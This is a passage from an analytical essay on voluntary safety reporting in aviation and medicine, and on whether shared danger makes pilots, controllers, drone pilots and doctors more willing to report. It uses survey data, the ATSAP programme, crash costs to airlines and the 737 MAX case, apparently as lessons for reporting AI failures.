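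Pilots may stay silent even about a persistent fault at one airport, where shared fate should give them the strongest motive to report. In March 2019 an Embraer 145 came down on snow-covered grass beside the runway at Presque Isle, Maine, partly because of a fault in the instrument landing system, whose radio signals guide aircraft to the runway. Global Aerospace's *Safety Reporting*, a page from an aviation insurer, quotes the NTSB's finding that at least six pilots had had problems with the signal in the previous five days. None of them, including the first officer of the aircraft that crashed, had filed a report with their company's safety programme.

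Differences between countries suggest that pilots' willingness to report depends on trust in their employer. Airlines use the term "just culture" for a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness. In *Australian Flight Crews’ Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies*, 54% of 270 pilots lacked confidence in their employer's policy, and so reported selectively or not at all, mostly because they feared reprisals. A later survey put similar questions to 539 pilots in Europe, where the law defines just culture. According to *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting*, 84% of the Europeans trusted their airline's policy, compared with 57% of the Australians. Among the Europeans, 33% had failed to report something or had reported it incompletely, compared with 53% of the Australians. Shared fate can hardly explain these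 differences, since an airliner is about as dangerous to its pilots in Europe as in Australia. The law may not explain them either, because the airlines differ in other ways and the pilots were describing their own conduct.

Pilots do seem to care about reporting. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock (2015), in *Investigating Reporting Culture Amongst Pilots*, interviewed 39 British pilots, all of whom had filed safety reports and accepted that doing so was part of the job. They were probably keener than average, because the researchers chose them from 504 people who volunteered after an email to more than 10,000 licence holders. The few from very small airlines seemed to feel more exposed, because a report can't be anonymous when only a handful of people could have written it. Fatigue is a contentious subject at larger airlines too. BALPA, the British pilots' union, cites a survey in which 93% of pilots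 agreed that their colleagues took safety seriously, but it also found that pilots lacked confidence in how their companies treated reports of fatigue. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, some US airline pilots told the NTSB that they hesitated to use fatigue programmes because they feared retribution.

A pilot can also file a report but leave out the most useful part because it is embarrassing. *Why learning opportunities from aviation incidents are lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots and found that they offered especially few opportunities to learn when a pilot's poor decision had caused the incident. Confidential reports contained more about underlying weaknesses, such as those in an airline's organisation.

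### Pilots who hide illness

Pilots have a reason to hide health problems, even though shared fate should most easily motivate them to report these. A pilot who collapses or becomes confused at the controls may die, and he can remove the danger at once by not flying. But he needs a medical certificate to work, and the examiner who issues it relies partly on what he chooses to admit.

Norwegian researchers emailed 9,027 people who held or had applied for aviation medical certificates, including commercial pilots, private pilots and air traffic controllers, and 1,616 answered anonymously. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Aeromedical Confessions* reports that 11.6% admitted not telling an examiner the whole truth. The most common subject was alcohol or drugs (5.4% of respondents), followed by physical health (4.2%), mental health (3.3%) and medication (1.7%). When asked why they or people they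 knew had done this, 69% chose the consequences for a career. Among respondents who were not first-time applicants, 49% knew a colleague who had withheld something.

Commercial pilots were the most likely to admit withholding information, at 15.9%. The risk to their livelihood is a more obvious explanation than fear of dying, since most private pilots don't fly for a living. If fear of dying were the main influence on what people disclosed, commercial pilots should not have had the highest rate, because private pilots would die in a crash just as surely and controllers would not be in the aircraft.

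However, only 21 of the 188 people who had withheld information said that doing so could have affected flight safety to some extent or more. Their silence may therefore show that they misjudged the danger, or convinced themselves there was none, rather than that they knowingly put their jobs ahead of their lives. They judged others more harshly. Of those who knew a colleague who had done the same, 31% thought it had affected safety to a high extent.

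Surveys elsewhere have found even more reluctance, although they asked different questions. In *Pilot mental health is a safety issue, not a stigma*, the psychiatrist Lesaca (2026) cites a 2022 study in which more than half of US pilots had avoided health care because they feared losing their certificate. Lesaca notes that the FAA eventually refuses few of the applicants who disclose a condition, but that they may first spend months on the ground and pay for expensive assessments. *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, an anonymous online survey of 1,220 pilots, found that 28.3% would not tell their examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing the certificate. Only 54% said they would be willing to disclose such symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer, which suggests that shame or privacy would keep some pilots quiet even without a threat to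 their jobs.

All these figures depend on people admitting things in a survey. A 2006 study, which the Flight Safety Foundation also describes, instead used post-mortem tests on 4,143 pilots killed in accidents. The tests found psychotropic drugs, which include antidepressants and stimulants, in 223 pilots, only 14 of whom had declared them. Heart and blood-pressure medicines were declared more often, by 69 of the 149 pilots who had used them. The drugs did not necessarily cause the crashes, but *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that unreported health problems were related to 5% of fatal accidents in US general aviation (mostly private flying) in 2015, and says the true share was probably higher.

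The reporting rule helps explain this behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a pilot's condition has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing him in a crash if he keeps flying. If he values his life at $10 million, removing that risk is worth $100 to him. If telling the examiner carries a 10% risk of losing $200,000 in income, disclosure costs him $20,000 on average. Shared fate would give him enough reason to disclose only if his chance of dying were above 1 in 500, and an airline pilot's risk is reduced because he can expect a colleague in the next seat to take over if he falls ill. He would also be risking his passengers' lives, so concern for them ought to matter more than his own survival.

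In the best-known case of a pilot hiding an illness, the first officer of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately flew it into the French Alps in 2015, killing all 150 people on board. He had concealed serious psychiatric symptoms, and French investigators concluded that he feared for his job, according to *Germanwings Report Cites Self-Reporting Failure, German Law* (Polek, 2016). The surveys found the same fear. But the case doesn't test whether shared fate restrains other pilots, because the prospect of dying in a crash cannot restrain someone who intends to die.

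### Does danger make pilots careful?

People in medicine have argued for years about whether pilots are safer than doctors because pilots would die from their own mistakes. Paul Levy, who used to run a Boston hospital, attacked the idea in 2013 on his blog, Running a Hospital. He was reporting a talk by Terry Fairbanks, who directed a US centre for human factors in health care. Fairbanks denied that any pilot follows procedures because he expects to crash otherwise, and credited a strong safety culture and rules that account for how people actually make mistakes. Levy added that indifference to patients is not why doctors skip procedures.

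Fairbanks supported this by arguing that most errors are slips in tasks that experts have done so often that they no longer think about them. A warning sign doesn't help much in that state, and presumably the thought of dying doesn't either. TWA 514 supports him in a different way, because its captain was thinking hard. He saw the 3,400 feet on the chart and had as much to lose as anyone, but he reasoned that it didn't apply and didn't ask the controller. Still, "no pilot" is surely too strong. The captain who did ask, half an hour earlier, may well have been thinking of the mountains.

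The argument about slips doesn't apply to reporting, which is deliberate. A pilot has days after the event to decide whether to describe what happened, so his motives have time to influence him. But the danger has passed by then, so Fairbanks could be right that survival is a weak motive for reporting, though for a different reason from the one he gives about following rules. When he mentions reporting, he warns that disciplining people for slips will lead them to hide what happened. The history of ASRS and the surveys support that warning.

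Safety culture is also only a partial explanation. The 86 pilots in Haslbeck's study worked for one airline and presumably shared much of its culture, but they reported every hard landing and almost no fatigue. To explain both, "culture" has to mean something more specific than a general concern for safety.

A defender of shared fate does better to argue that danger may have shaped the institutions that now make reporting normal than to insist that pilots think about death when they fill in forms. The danger gave pilots a reason to organise around safety that few other employees have. In 1975 their union was strong enough to tell the FAA that it could not receive the reports, and the FAA gave way. According to the FAA's *NASA Reporting*, a committee drawn from across aviation helped to develop ASRS from the beginning, and its involvement was a major factor in the system's success. Younger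 pilots then joined a profession in which filing reports was already expected, and the British pilots whom Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock interviewed felt that reporting was best learned on the job. On this account, the danger would still explain why pilots report today, even if they do so out of habit or duty with no thought for their own safety.

This is plausible but hard to prove, because the union was also protecting its members' licences. Its objection to the FAA would make just as much sense if it cared only about job security. The timing also shows that shared danger was not enough, though it may have been necessary. Pilots had shared their passengers' danger for decades, and reporting schemes had existed since the early 1940s, before one finally worked in 1976. That took a crash that killed 92 people, officials willing to give up control of the reports, and an agency that pilots did not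 fear.

The reply also changes what AI developers would need to copy. If danger mattered mainly in getting the institutions built, people who face no physical risk could still report well once those institutions exist. The hard part would be building them without a workforce that demands them to protect its own lives. Surveys of pilots can't separate the effect of danger from the effect of the institutions, because every pilot has both. Aviation also employs people on the ground, who have the institutions without the danger of flying.

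## Reporting by controllers, dispatchers, drone pilots and doctors

An air traffic controller who puts two airliners on a collision course may kill hundreds of people but will not be physically hurt. Otherwise, controllers have a lot in common with pilots. They work in the same system, answer to the same regulator and have a strong union. If people report because they share the danger, controllers should report much less than pilots do.

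For a long time, controllers reported very little, although ASRS accepted their reports and offered them protection from FAA discipline. According to NASA figures in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012), the reports that controllers sent directly to ASRS between 2001 and 2011 peaked at 1,689 in 2006 and averaged about 730 a year. Connell put their usual share of all reports to ASRS at about 1%.

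### What ATSAP changed

The FAA began the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) in July 2008 under an agreement with the controllers' union, and had extended it to every air traffic facility by October 2010. A controller files a report online, and analysts remove the controller's name before passing it to a committee made up of an FAA air traffic manager, a union representative, and someone from the FAA office that oversees air traffic safety. All three must agree on what to do. Once they accept a report, the FAA can't discipline the controller over the event, though the committee can recommend extra training.

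NASA began receiving copies of ATSAP reports on 12 November 2009. It counted 8,474 in 2010, five times as many reports as controllers had sent it in 2006, their peak year, and 7,826 in 2011. Connell said that controllers' share of the intake had risen to about 10%. Her percentages are rough. ASRS received about 54,800 reports a year from all groups between 2008 and 2011, so controllers' reports would be about 3% of a typical year's intake in 2006 and about 15% in 2010.

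Some controllers had switched forms, and direct reports to ASRS fell to 56 in 2011, the lowest number in the period. But controllers had never sent ASRS more than 1,689 reports in a year, so most of the 8,474 must have been reports that NASA would not otherwise have received.

Controllers were in no more danger in 2010 than in 2006, so danger can't explain the increase. The scheme had changed, though it is hard to know which part of it mattered most. Their employer had signed the agreement, their union had a vote on every case, and the committees could press the FAA to fix problems. After reports from Chicago that a runway's temporary shortening had been poorly communicated, the FAA issued a nationwide order. By June 2012 the committees had made 79 formal requests for corrective action, and the FAA had completed 29 of them.

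*Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, contains good evidence that controllers were not only seeking immunity for mistakes that someone would have found anyway. In the 2011 fiscal year, ATSAP received 3,194 reports of events that were already in the FAA's quality assurance database and 5,279 of events that were not. The auditors read a sample of 70 from the second group and found four that mentioned a conversation with a supervisor, so managers did know about some of these events. They estimated that about 6% of the 5,279 were misclassified, which leaves almost 5,000 events in one year that controllers disclosed when their managers apparently knew nothing about them.

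A controller can't be certain that nobody will replay the radar recording, so some of these reports may have been filed as insurance. But the auditors found that committees, on instructions from management, had been ignoring the 24-hour deadline that applied to some reports, to make the programme more popular. A controller who cared only about immunity would therefore have done better to wait and file only if someone noticed. Controllers who did this would mostly have added to the 3,194.

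The rise in reporting also made air traffic control look more dangerous. Official counts of operational errors, in which a controller lets aircraft get closer together than the rules allow, rose from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting.

### Two counts of the same programme

The inspector general counted more than 41,000 ATSAP reports by the end of 2011, but NASA counted 17,216. Part of the difference arises because the inspector general counted from July 2008 and NASA from November 2009.

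They can't easily explain all of it. If NASA received a copy of every report after November 2009, nearly 24,000 must have arrived in the 16 months before, or about 1,500 a month, while the FAA was still introducing the programme facility by facility. After that, when the programme was larger, NASA received about 670 a month.

A likelier explanation is that NASA did not receive, or did not count, every kind of report. ATSAP takes event reports, which describe something that happened, and safety problem reports, which describe faulty procedures, equipment or publications. Just over 28,000 of the 41,000 reports were event reports. In fiscal 2011 the two main categories of event report totaled about 8,500, close to NASA's yearly totals of 8,474 and 7,826. These numbers suggest that NASA's figures consist mainly of event reports. ATSAP's analysts also link reports from several people about the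 same event, and if NASA received only one copy for each event, that would also lower its count.

Either count supports the main point. The smaller one already shows a fivefold increase over the best year of direct reports.

### What the inspector general disliked

About half of ATSAP's event reports went unverified. The committee could check a report with the facility where the event happened only if the event was already in the FAA's database. Otherwise it made no enquiries, because calling the facility would have revealed the mistake to the controller's managers. The inspector general concluded that any safety trend calculated from such data was "unreliable at best". Managers who asked for information about their own facilities also had trouble getting usable data. One received a file with so many times and positions removed that he couldn't analyse it.

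This matters a lot for safety statistics but less for judging who is willing to report. A controller who misremembers how close two aircraft came has still volunteered the event. Padded report counts would be a bigger problem, and the auditors found six employees who had each filed more than 100 reports by July 2011. But ATSAP received tens of thousands of reports, and those six employees can't account for much of the total.

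The other criticism was that ATSAP risked looking like an amnesty. Committees had accepted reports about controllers who fell asleep or watched videos on duty, and acceptance protected those controllers from discipline. By December 2011, committees had rejected only eight of more than 28,000 event reports under the clause that covers gross negligence. In fiscal 2011, they assigned extra training in 108 of about 8,500 cases. In one case, a controller who had been qualified in a position for eight days let a light aircraft and a Boeing 737 get dangerously close. The committee refused a manager's request to retrain the controller, on the grounds that the controller had no history of poor performance.

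In the reporting rule, ATSAP made C very small and B fairly large, and people whose physical L_own was zero filed reports. The program also reduced accountability, and someone who thinks that sleeping controllers should face discipline may find that loss too great.

Unlike ASRS, ATSAP also accepts reports about accidents, including fatal ones. The inspector general wanted to exclude them because investigators reach a crash within hours and would learn the facts anyway. The FAA refused because it thought employees might be more candid in an ATSAP report than in an interview with an investigator. ATSAP may therefore be a better precedent than ASRS for schemes such as SAFE, which would cover AI failures that have already harmed someone.

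### Reports per head

Controllers send fewer reports than pilots partly because there are fewer controllers. NASA published the number of reports it received from each occupation in February 2026. The last column of the table below divides the number of pilots' reports by the number from each group. Pilots sent 17.7 times as many reports as controllers, so the two groups reported equally often per person if there are 17.7 pilots for each controller. If there are fewer pilots than that for each controller, pilots reported more often.

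| Group | Reports, February 2026 | Aboard the aircraft? | Pilots' reports for each of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air carrier and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | Yes | 3.6 |
| Controllers | 266 | No | 17.7 |
| Mechanics | 260 | Seldom | 18.1 |
| Dispatchers | 233 | No | 20.2 |

Based on workforces of roughly 100,000 US airline pilots and 14,000 FAA controllers, pilots filed about 47 reports per 1,000 people that month and controllers filed about 19. Pilots reported about two and a half times as often, which is the pattern the sceptics predict.

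The other groups don't fit the shared-fate explanation. The roughly 130,000 flight attendants would die in a crash along with the pilots, but they filed only about 10 reports per 1,000 workers. Controllers, who work on the ground, reported at almost twice that rate. Flight attendants would have the higher rate only if there were fewer than about 69,000 of them, little more than half the estimate. Mechanics, who number around 140,000, filed about two reports per 1,000.

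Dispatchers may be the hardest group for the sceptics to explain. A dispatcher plans and follows airline flights from an office, and shares legal responsibility for each one with its captain. One dispatcher can follow many flights, so airlines need relatively few dispatchers. If there are fewer than about 5,000, they report more often per head than pilots do.

Some of this is probably because people in different jobs see different things. Dispatchers and controllers follow flights as they happen. Flight attendants see little of how the crew flies the aircraft, and a mechanic may never learn that a part he fitted came loose a month later. The waiver also matters more to people with more to lose. Pilots, dispatchers and many mechanics hold certificates that the FAA can suspend, but ASRS's waiver excludes controllers covered by ATSAP.

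NASA's figures also depend on how reports reach it. Many airlines run their own protected reporting programmes, which were the model for ATSAP, and pass copies to ASRS. NASA may therefore count a pilot who reported only to his airline. Its monthly table doesn't separate these copies from direct reports, for pilots or for controllers. The rate of 47 per 1,000 is somewhat too high, because NASA's pilot category includes air taxi pilots, whom the round figure of 100,000 leaves out. Both pilots of an airliner may also report the same event.

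The controllers' reporting rate has also changed a great deal. In 2010 NASA received about 700 ATSAP reports a month. If the FAA had 15,000 controllers at the time, that was 47 reports per 1,000 controllers a month, the same as the rate for airline pilots in February 2026. Controllers may report less than they used to, or ATSAP may pass on fewer copies to NASA. Either way, people in no physical danger have reported about as often as pilots do, at least for a while.

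### Drone pilots and "lack of shared fate"

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "lack of shared fate" to describe the position of a pilot who sits on the ground. According to *Mind Over Drone* (Ley and Carnaroli, 2026), research suggests that this could make a pilot fly more aggressively, or react too slowly because the threat doesn't feel immediate.

Joslin, in *Remote control*, thinks transcripts of US military drone accidents show signs of this. He describes the general attitude as laissez-faire. One crew member remarked, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky." But crews aboard aircraft also joke at bad moments, and a few lines from crashes can't show how most remote pilots behave.

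Drones also make an imperfect test, because most of them carry nobody. Their pilots have less to fear than other pilots, but they also have fewer people to protect, and either difference could make them take more risks. Crashing a drone is also sometimes the right decision. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, explains that a remote pilot in an emergency may deliberately bring the aircraft down somewhere empty, whereas a pilot on board would try to save it. NASA chose more than 280 emergency sites in advance for its wildfire-monitoring flights in 2007. Joslin is more worried about plans for remote pilots to fly air taxis, or to take over an airliner if its only pilot falls ill. Those pilots would be responsible for passengers' lives without sharing the danger.

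### Why drones crash more often

Drones have more accidents than crewed aircraft. Hobbs cites an estimate that in the early 2000s some types crashed between 30 and 300 times as often as general aviation aircraft. The US Army reported 49.3 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for its drones and 4.4 for its crewed aircraft. In 2015 the US Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9 drones per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 crewed aircraft. Hobbs considers figures for destroyed aircraft more reliable because they are less prone to underreporting.

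The Army acknowledged that its own figure for the drone mishap rate might be too low because of significant underreporting. This is the closest to direct evidence that people report less when they don't share the danger, but it is weak. Hobbs gives no comparable estimate of how many mishaps in crewed aircraft go unreported. Crews might also leave a damaged drone unreported because it was cheap and nobody was hurt, so they thought the event mattered little to anyone.

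The accidents themselves have several other explanations. Many drones use parts that no regulator has certified, and have few backup systems. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), an Army safety officer reports that equipment failures cause most of the Army's drone mishaps. Merlin's *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft* gives estimates of the human contribution that range from 21% to 68%.

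In Koch's figures for one drone, the Shadow, human error caused 17% of mishaps in the three fiscal years before 2019 and 40% from 2019 to 2021. This rise is particularly hard to explain by a lack of danger to the pilots, because they were on the ground throughout. The fleet's yearly flying fell from 77,286 hours in 2017 to about 30,700 in 2021, so lack of practice may have contributed, though Koch mainly blames poor supervision, poor training and crews that didn't follow their checklists.

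Remote pilots also miss much of what other pilots sense physically. They can't hear hail on the fuselage, smell smoke or feel the aircraft level off. Shortly before one drone crashed, its pilot apparently didn't know it was flying upside down. A satellite link can delay the aircraft's visible response to a command by a second or more. *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (Shively, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) points out that airline pilots make mistakes fairly often but quickly catch most of them, and that distance may make it harder for remote pilots to catch theirs.

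Badly designed controls add to the risk of error. One pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues that he had shut down the engine by mistake while lowering the landing gear, because the two switches were next to each other. A pilot who feared a crash could have made the same mistake.

### Experiments with motion

Researchers could test the effect of danger by making remote pilots feel as though they were aboard. Joslin reports that pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when researchers add motion to a control station so that the pilots feel the aircraft's movements. He interprets this as the effect of a simulated shared fate.

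Motion tells a remote pilot what the aircraft is doing, so pilots who fly more gently with motion may have a better feel for the aircraft rather than a greater fear of crashing. In *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (2014), researchers asked people to hover a simulated vehicle and varied how strongly they felt its motion. The researchers added motion to improve awareness of the vehicle, which does not require anyone to be frightened. Hing and Oh (2009), in *Development of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Piloting System with Integrated Motion Cueing*, had already built a motion platform to improve remote piloting. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some pilots the same information on a screen, or by charging them a small sum for each crash without adding any motion.

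People can also become reckless for reasons unrelated to their own danger. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) describes a study in which participants landed drones with and without an automated assistant. As they came to trust the assistant, they flew faster, descended more aggressively and put less effort into finding the target. Their average landing error rose from 8 to 11 centimetres, and four of the five failed assisted landings came in the last four attempts. Without the assistant, they improved with practice. Participants were on the ground in both conditions, so the difference came from their confidence in the assistant.

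Dahl (2018) surveyed people in crewed and uncrewed aviation about safety, risk and their organisations' safety culture, and found no overall difference between the groups. The study was limited, and people who take more risks may not describe themselves that way. Hobbs treats the effect of shared fate on remote pilots' decisions as an open question, and later evidence hasn't settled it.

### What drone pilots report

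NASA receives very few drone reports. Ley and Carnaroli put the total at nearly 700 by 2025, or about 18 a month, whereas general aviation pilots sent 1,418 in February 2026.

The low number of reports from drone pilots, 18 a month, fits what the sceptics would expect, but it could also have other causes. NASA introduced a special form for drone operators only in 2021, and people who learned to fly a drone from online lessons may never have had an instructor who told them to file reports. Many drone mishaps also result in only a broken propeller and offer no lesson for other pilots. Without knowing how many hours drone pilots fly, or how many hazards they meet, nobody can work out what share of those hazards goes unreported.

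Drone pilots seem fairly willing to talk when asked. Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2021) had so little incident data for *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that they collected their own by asking remote pilots to recall hazardous events and mistakes. The pilot who shut down his engine was one of them. Others described an aircraft whose emergency route would have taken it through high ground, and a crew that lost contact with its drone and then couldn't find the controllers' phone number. Several of these stories were embarrassing, and the people who told them had not been in danger. Volunteers in a focus group are more forthcoming than most of their colleagues, but these volunteers did describe errors that might otherwise have stayed private.

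### Doctors

When a surgeon makes a mistake, the patient suffers the physical harm. Fairbanks and Levy argued about whether this makes doctors less careful than pilots. Doctors also report very few mistakes, but whether this is because the patient bears the harm is a separate question.

Anderson, Stephens and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, surveyed surgeons at the University of Kentucky. They invited 116 and received 39 usable responses, 24 from senior surgeons and 15 from residents (doctors still in specialist training). Of those who answered the question, 46% of residents and 29% of senior surgeons had filed at least one incident report in the previous year. These figures are unreliable because the answer choices on the printed questionnaire started at "1-2", with no option for zero. People who agree to answer a survey about safety may also report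 more incidents than their colleagues.

Near misses were especially likely to go unreported. Staff reported them never, rarely or only sometimes, according to 80% of residents and 57% of senior surgeons. Most of those who answered a later question said they typically reported only events that had caused significant harm. A hospital with these habits would lose most of what it could learn from events that harmed no patient.

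The surgeons' reasons were similar to those in the surveys of pilots. Two-thirds felt that a report targeted the person rather than the problem. Almost as many said they heard too little about what changed afterwards, although 72% believed their supervisors did act on safety concerns. Views also differed by rank. Among residents, 60% disagreed that staff felt comfortable speaking up when someone senior did something unsafe, and only 20% thought people in authority were open to such concerns, compared with two-thirds of senior surgeons.

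None of these complaints is about personal danger, but facing no such danger could still affect whether people report. Someone asked why they failed to report is unlikely to answer that the mistake couldn't have killed them. Comparing how much each profession leaves unreported is more informative. Anderson and colleagues cite estimates that between 50% and 96% of patient safety events in the United States go unreported. The airline pilots in Haslbeck's survey left out just as much about fatigue and unstable approaches, even though their own lives were at risk. If pilots mostly report what others might discover, surgeons have even less reason to report a near miss, which often leaves no trace.

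Hospitals have also copied aviation's reporting forms more closely than its institutions. A surgeon's report usually goes to the hospital that employs her, much as pilots' reports went to the FAA in 1975. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals, tried to fix this in 2000 by having NASA run a confidential system modelled on ASRS. Staff could then report to the same outside body that had won over pilots. But the department also kept an internal reporting system, so the number of reports NASA received would be a poor guide to staff's overall willingness to report.

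Smaller changes have had measurable effects on doctors' reporting without changing how safe doctors are from their own mistakes. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which a hospital promised doctors a reply from another doctor within a week of each report, explaining what had happened as a result. The share of incident reports that came from doctors doubled. Anderson and colleagues also cite a study of 73 residents whose reports rose from one a month to ten, as a sign that many doctors don't know what they are supposed to report.

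Nurses file most of the reports that hospitals do receive. A surgical error is no more dangerous to a nurse than to a surgeon, so fear for their own lives doesn't explain why nurses report more.

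## What a crash costs airlines and manufacturers

After a crash, an airline can lose an aircraft, owe hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation and lose bookings for months. Insurers pay much of this, and the rest is usually small compared with the harm to the people who died. The airline's share may still give it a good reason to prevent crashes, but it doesn't always give it a reason to report what might cause them.

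### Share prices after a crash

Economists often measure an airline's loss with an event study. They use its past share price and a market index to estimate how its shares would have moved without the crash, and attribute any further fall to the crash. Investors know that the airline has insurance, so the fall should roughly reflect the losses that insurance won't cover.

*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) examined US accidents from 1960 to 1985. Shareholders lost about 1% of their airline's value, or $4.5 million on average, a small fraction of the total cost to society.

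Later estimates are higher. *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues) describes a study of 138 disasters between 1962 and 2003, in which airline shares fell by an average of 2.8% within one trading day. For an airline worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $280 million. But a one-day fall may partly reflect investors' anxiety. The paper also cites a study which found that the stock market as a whole lost more than $60 billion on average after an aviation disaster, although the actual loss was no more than $1 billion, and that prices reversed within two days.

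Akyildirim and colleagues examined 610 incidents from 1995 to 2019. Share prices swung much more than usual in the ten days after an incident, especially when many people had died, but the swings returned to normal within 60 days. Shareholders may still have lost money, since a price can settle at a lower level.

Airlines do not always lose heavily from a crash. In one study of 783 accidents and incidents involving US airlines, only 2–3% were serious enough to hurt the airline financially. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) found in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* that losses grow with the number of deaths.

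The cost of a crash to an airline may also depend on whether the airline was to blame. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that shareholders lost money mainly when the airline was at fault. Alcaide, Celani and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Modeling of the Financial Impact of Air Crashes*, found that a fatal crash hurts the airline whatever the cause. Their sample had only eight accidents, four of them fatal, so it is weak evidence against the older result.

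A few airlines do suffer badly. Malaysia Airlines lost two airliners within five months in 2014, and the government then nationalised it.

Manufacturers usually lose less than airlines. In the study of 138 disasters, their shares fell by 0.8%, and Alcaide and colleagues found no loss. The exception is a crash that casts doubt on the aircraft. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that a fatal crash of this kind cost the manufacturer $21.3 million on average. According to Alcaide and colleagues, Chalk also found that the manufacturer's shares were down 0.97% after one day and 4.84% after eight, but hardly moved when the aircraft was not at fault. A manufacturer therefore has a lot to gain if investigators blame someone else.

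### Insurance and lost bookings

In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad, killing 260 people on board and on the ground. The head of one of its insurers told Fortune (2025) that claims would come to about $475 million, of which $125 million was for the aircraft and $350 million for liability. Insurers later set aside $410 million, according to Insurance Insider's *Air India crash reserve set at $410mn*.

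Airlines can't insure against losing passengers to competitors after a crash. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* reviews two studies of this loss. In the United States, the airline that crashed lost the equivalent of 10–15% of one month's traffic, or about 1% of a year's. In Taiwan, it lost about 22% of its traffic for two and a half months, or nearly 5% of a year's. Savage notes that airlines may cut fares after a crash, so the number of passengers can understate the damage. His US figure comes from Borenstein and Zimmerman, who were more cautious about it. They found little or no response from passengers before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards.

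The effect of a recent crash is hard to isolate. One travel agent told NDTV (*The Psychological Impact Of A Plane Crash*) that new bookings fell by 30–35% in the first week after the Ahmedabad crash, but his figure included the effect of the conflict between Israel and Iran. Air India's annual loss then doubled to 222 billion rupees. The Straits Times' *Air India turnaround could take up to a decade* (2026) lists the crash, closed airspace and expensive fuel among the causes.

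Share prices also may not reflect lost sales. Salon (2025) reported that American Airlines' share price held up after an American Airlines regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025. But the airline's chief executive said the crash had significantly reduced expected revenue, according to The EurAsian Times. Delta's chief executive also said that bookings stalled immediately.

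### Losses from the crash and losses from disclosure

Savage's model shows how these losses encourage an airline to fly safely. The airline's expected safety cost for each flight is

e(S) + (1 − S) × D

where S is the chance that the flight avoids a crash, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention to achieve that chance, and D is what a crash would cost it. Suppose, with invented figures, that D is $500 million and that better training would cut the chance of a crash by 1 in 10 million per flight. The training saves the airline $50 a flight, so it is worth buying at any lower price. If D were twice as large, the airline would be willing to pay up to $100.

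The formula does not depend on whether anyone outside the airline learns about the hazard, so D belongs in L_own in the reporting rule. Losses that arise only because the firm tells someone belong in C or G. For example, a manufacturer that admits a design fault may have to redesign the part, pay to retrain pilots or deliver its aircraft late, even if the fault would never have caused a crash.

| Loss | If the firm stays silent | What the loss encourages |
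|---|---|---|
| Destroyed aircraft, compensation, lost bookings | The firm still bears it after a crash | Preventing the crash |
| Redesign, retraining, delayed sales | The firm avoids or postpones it | Silence |
| Proof that the firm knew of the hazard | A court may never see it | Silence, or not writing things down |
| Penalty for concealment | The firm pays only if someone finds out | Disclosure, if discovery is likely |

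The prospect of losing money in a crash gives a firm a reason to warn others early only if it couldn't prevent the crash by quietly making a repair. If shareholders lose more when the firm is to blame, as Mitchell and Maloney found and Chalk also found, part of the loss depends on what investigators learn. The firm may then be able to reduce its loss by hiding an engineer's earlier warning, even though it can't hide the wreckage.

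Savage points out that an airline pays for prevention now but for crashes at some unknown later date, and that even a very careless airline may go several years without a visibly worse record. The costs of disclosure also usually begin at once. An airline close to bankruptcy might reasonably expect never to pay for a crash, so it has especially little reason to accept the costs of prevention or disclosure.

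### How visible an accident is

Helmreich (2000), in *On error management*, contrasts aviation with medicine. Air accidents are rare, highly visible and often kill many people at once, so they lead to exhaustive investigations and public reports. Medical errors harm one patient at a time and seldom make national news. He cites an estimate that these errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in the United States. Even the lower figure equals about 290 crashes of a full 150-seat airliner, yet medicine had no standard way to investigate its errors or share what it learned. Both fields faced the threat of lawsuits, so fear of them can't explain the whole difference.

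The visibility of crashes is a better explanation for accident investigation than for voluntary reporting. An airline gains little by keeping quiet about a crash that everyone has seen, but a near miss, like a surgeon's mistake, can go unseen.

Visible crashes could still encourage reporting indirectly. If a firm ignores a near miss, investigators may discover this after a crash, as they discovered the earlier warnings about the wording that misled the crew of TWA Flight 514. That gives managers a reason to act on warnings they already have, but it may also make them prefer not to receive warnings in writing.

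### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

Boeing had far more to lose from a crash than the averages suggest, because the 737 MAX was a new model and Boeing hoped to sell thousands of them. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. Boeing first intended it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to slower flight.

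Two of Boeing's technical pilots learned of the extension in 2016. They dealt with the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need for a new aircraft, and Boeing wanted that group to require no more than "Level B" training, which pilots can do on a computer instead of in a simulator. In an agreement with the Justice Department (2021), Boeing accepted that the two pilots had deceived the group about MCAS. The manuals and training materials didn't mention the system, and most pilots had never heard of it before the first crash, according to Michigan Public (2021).

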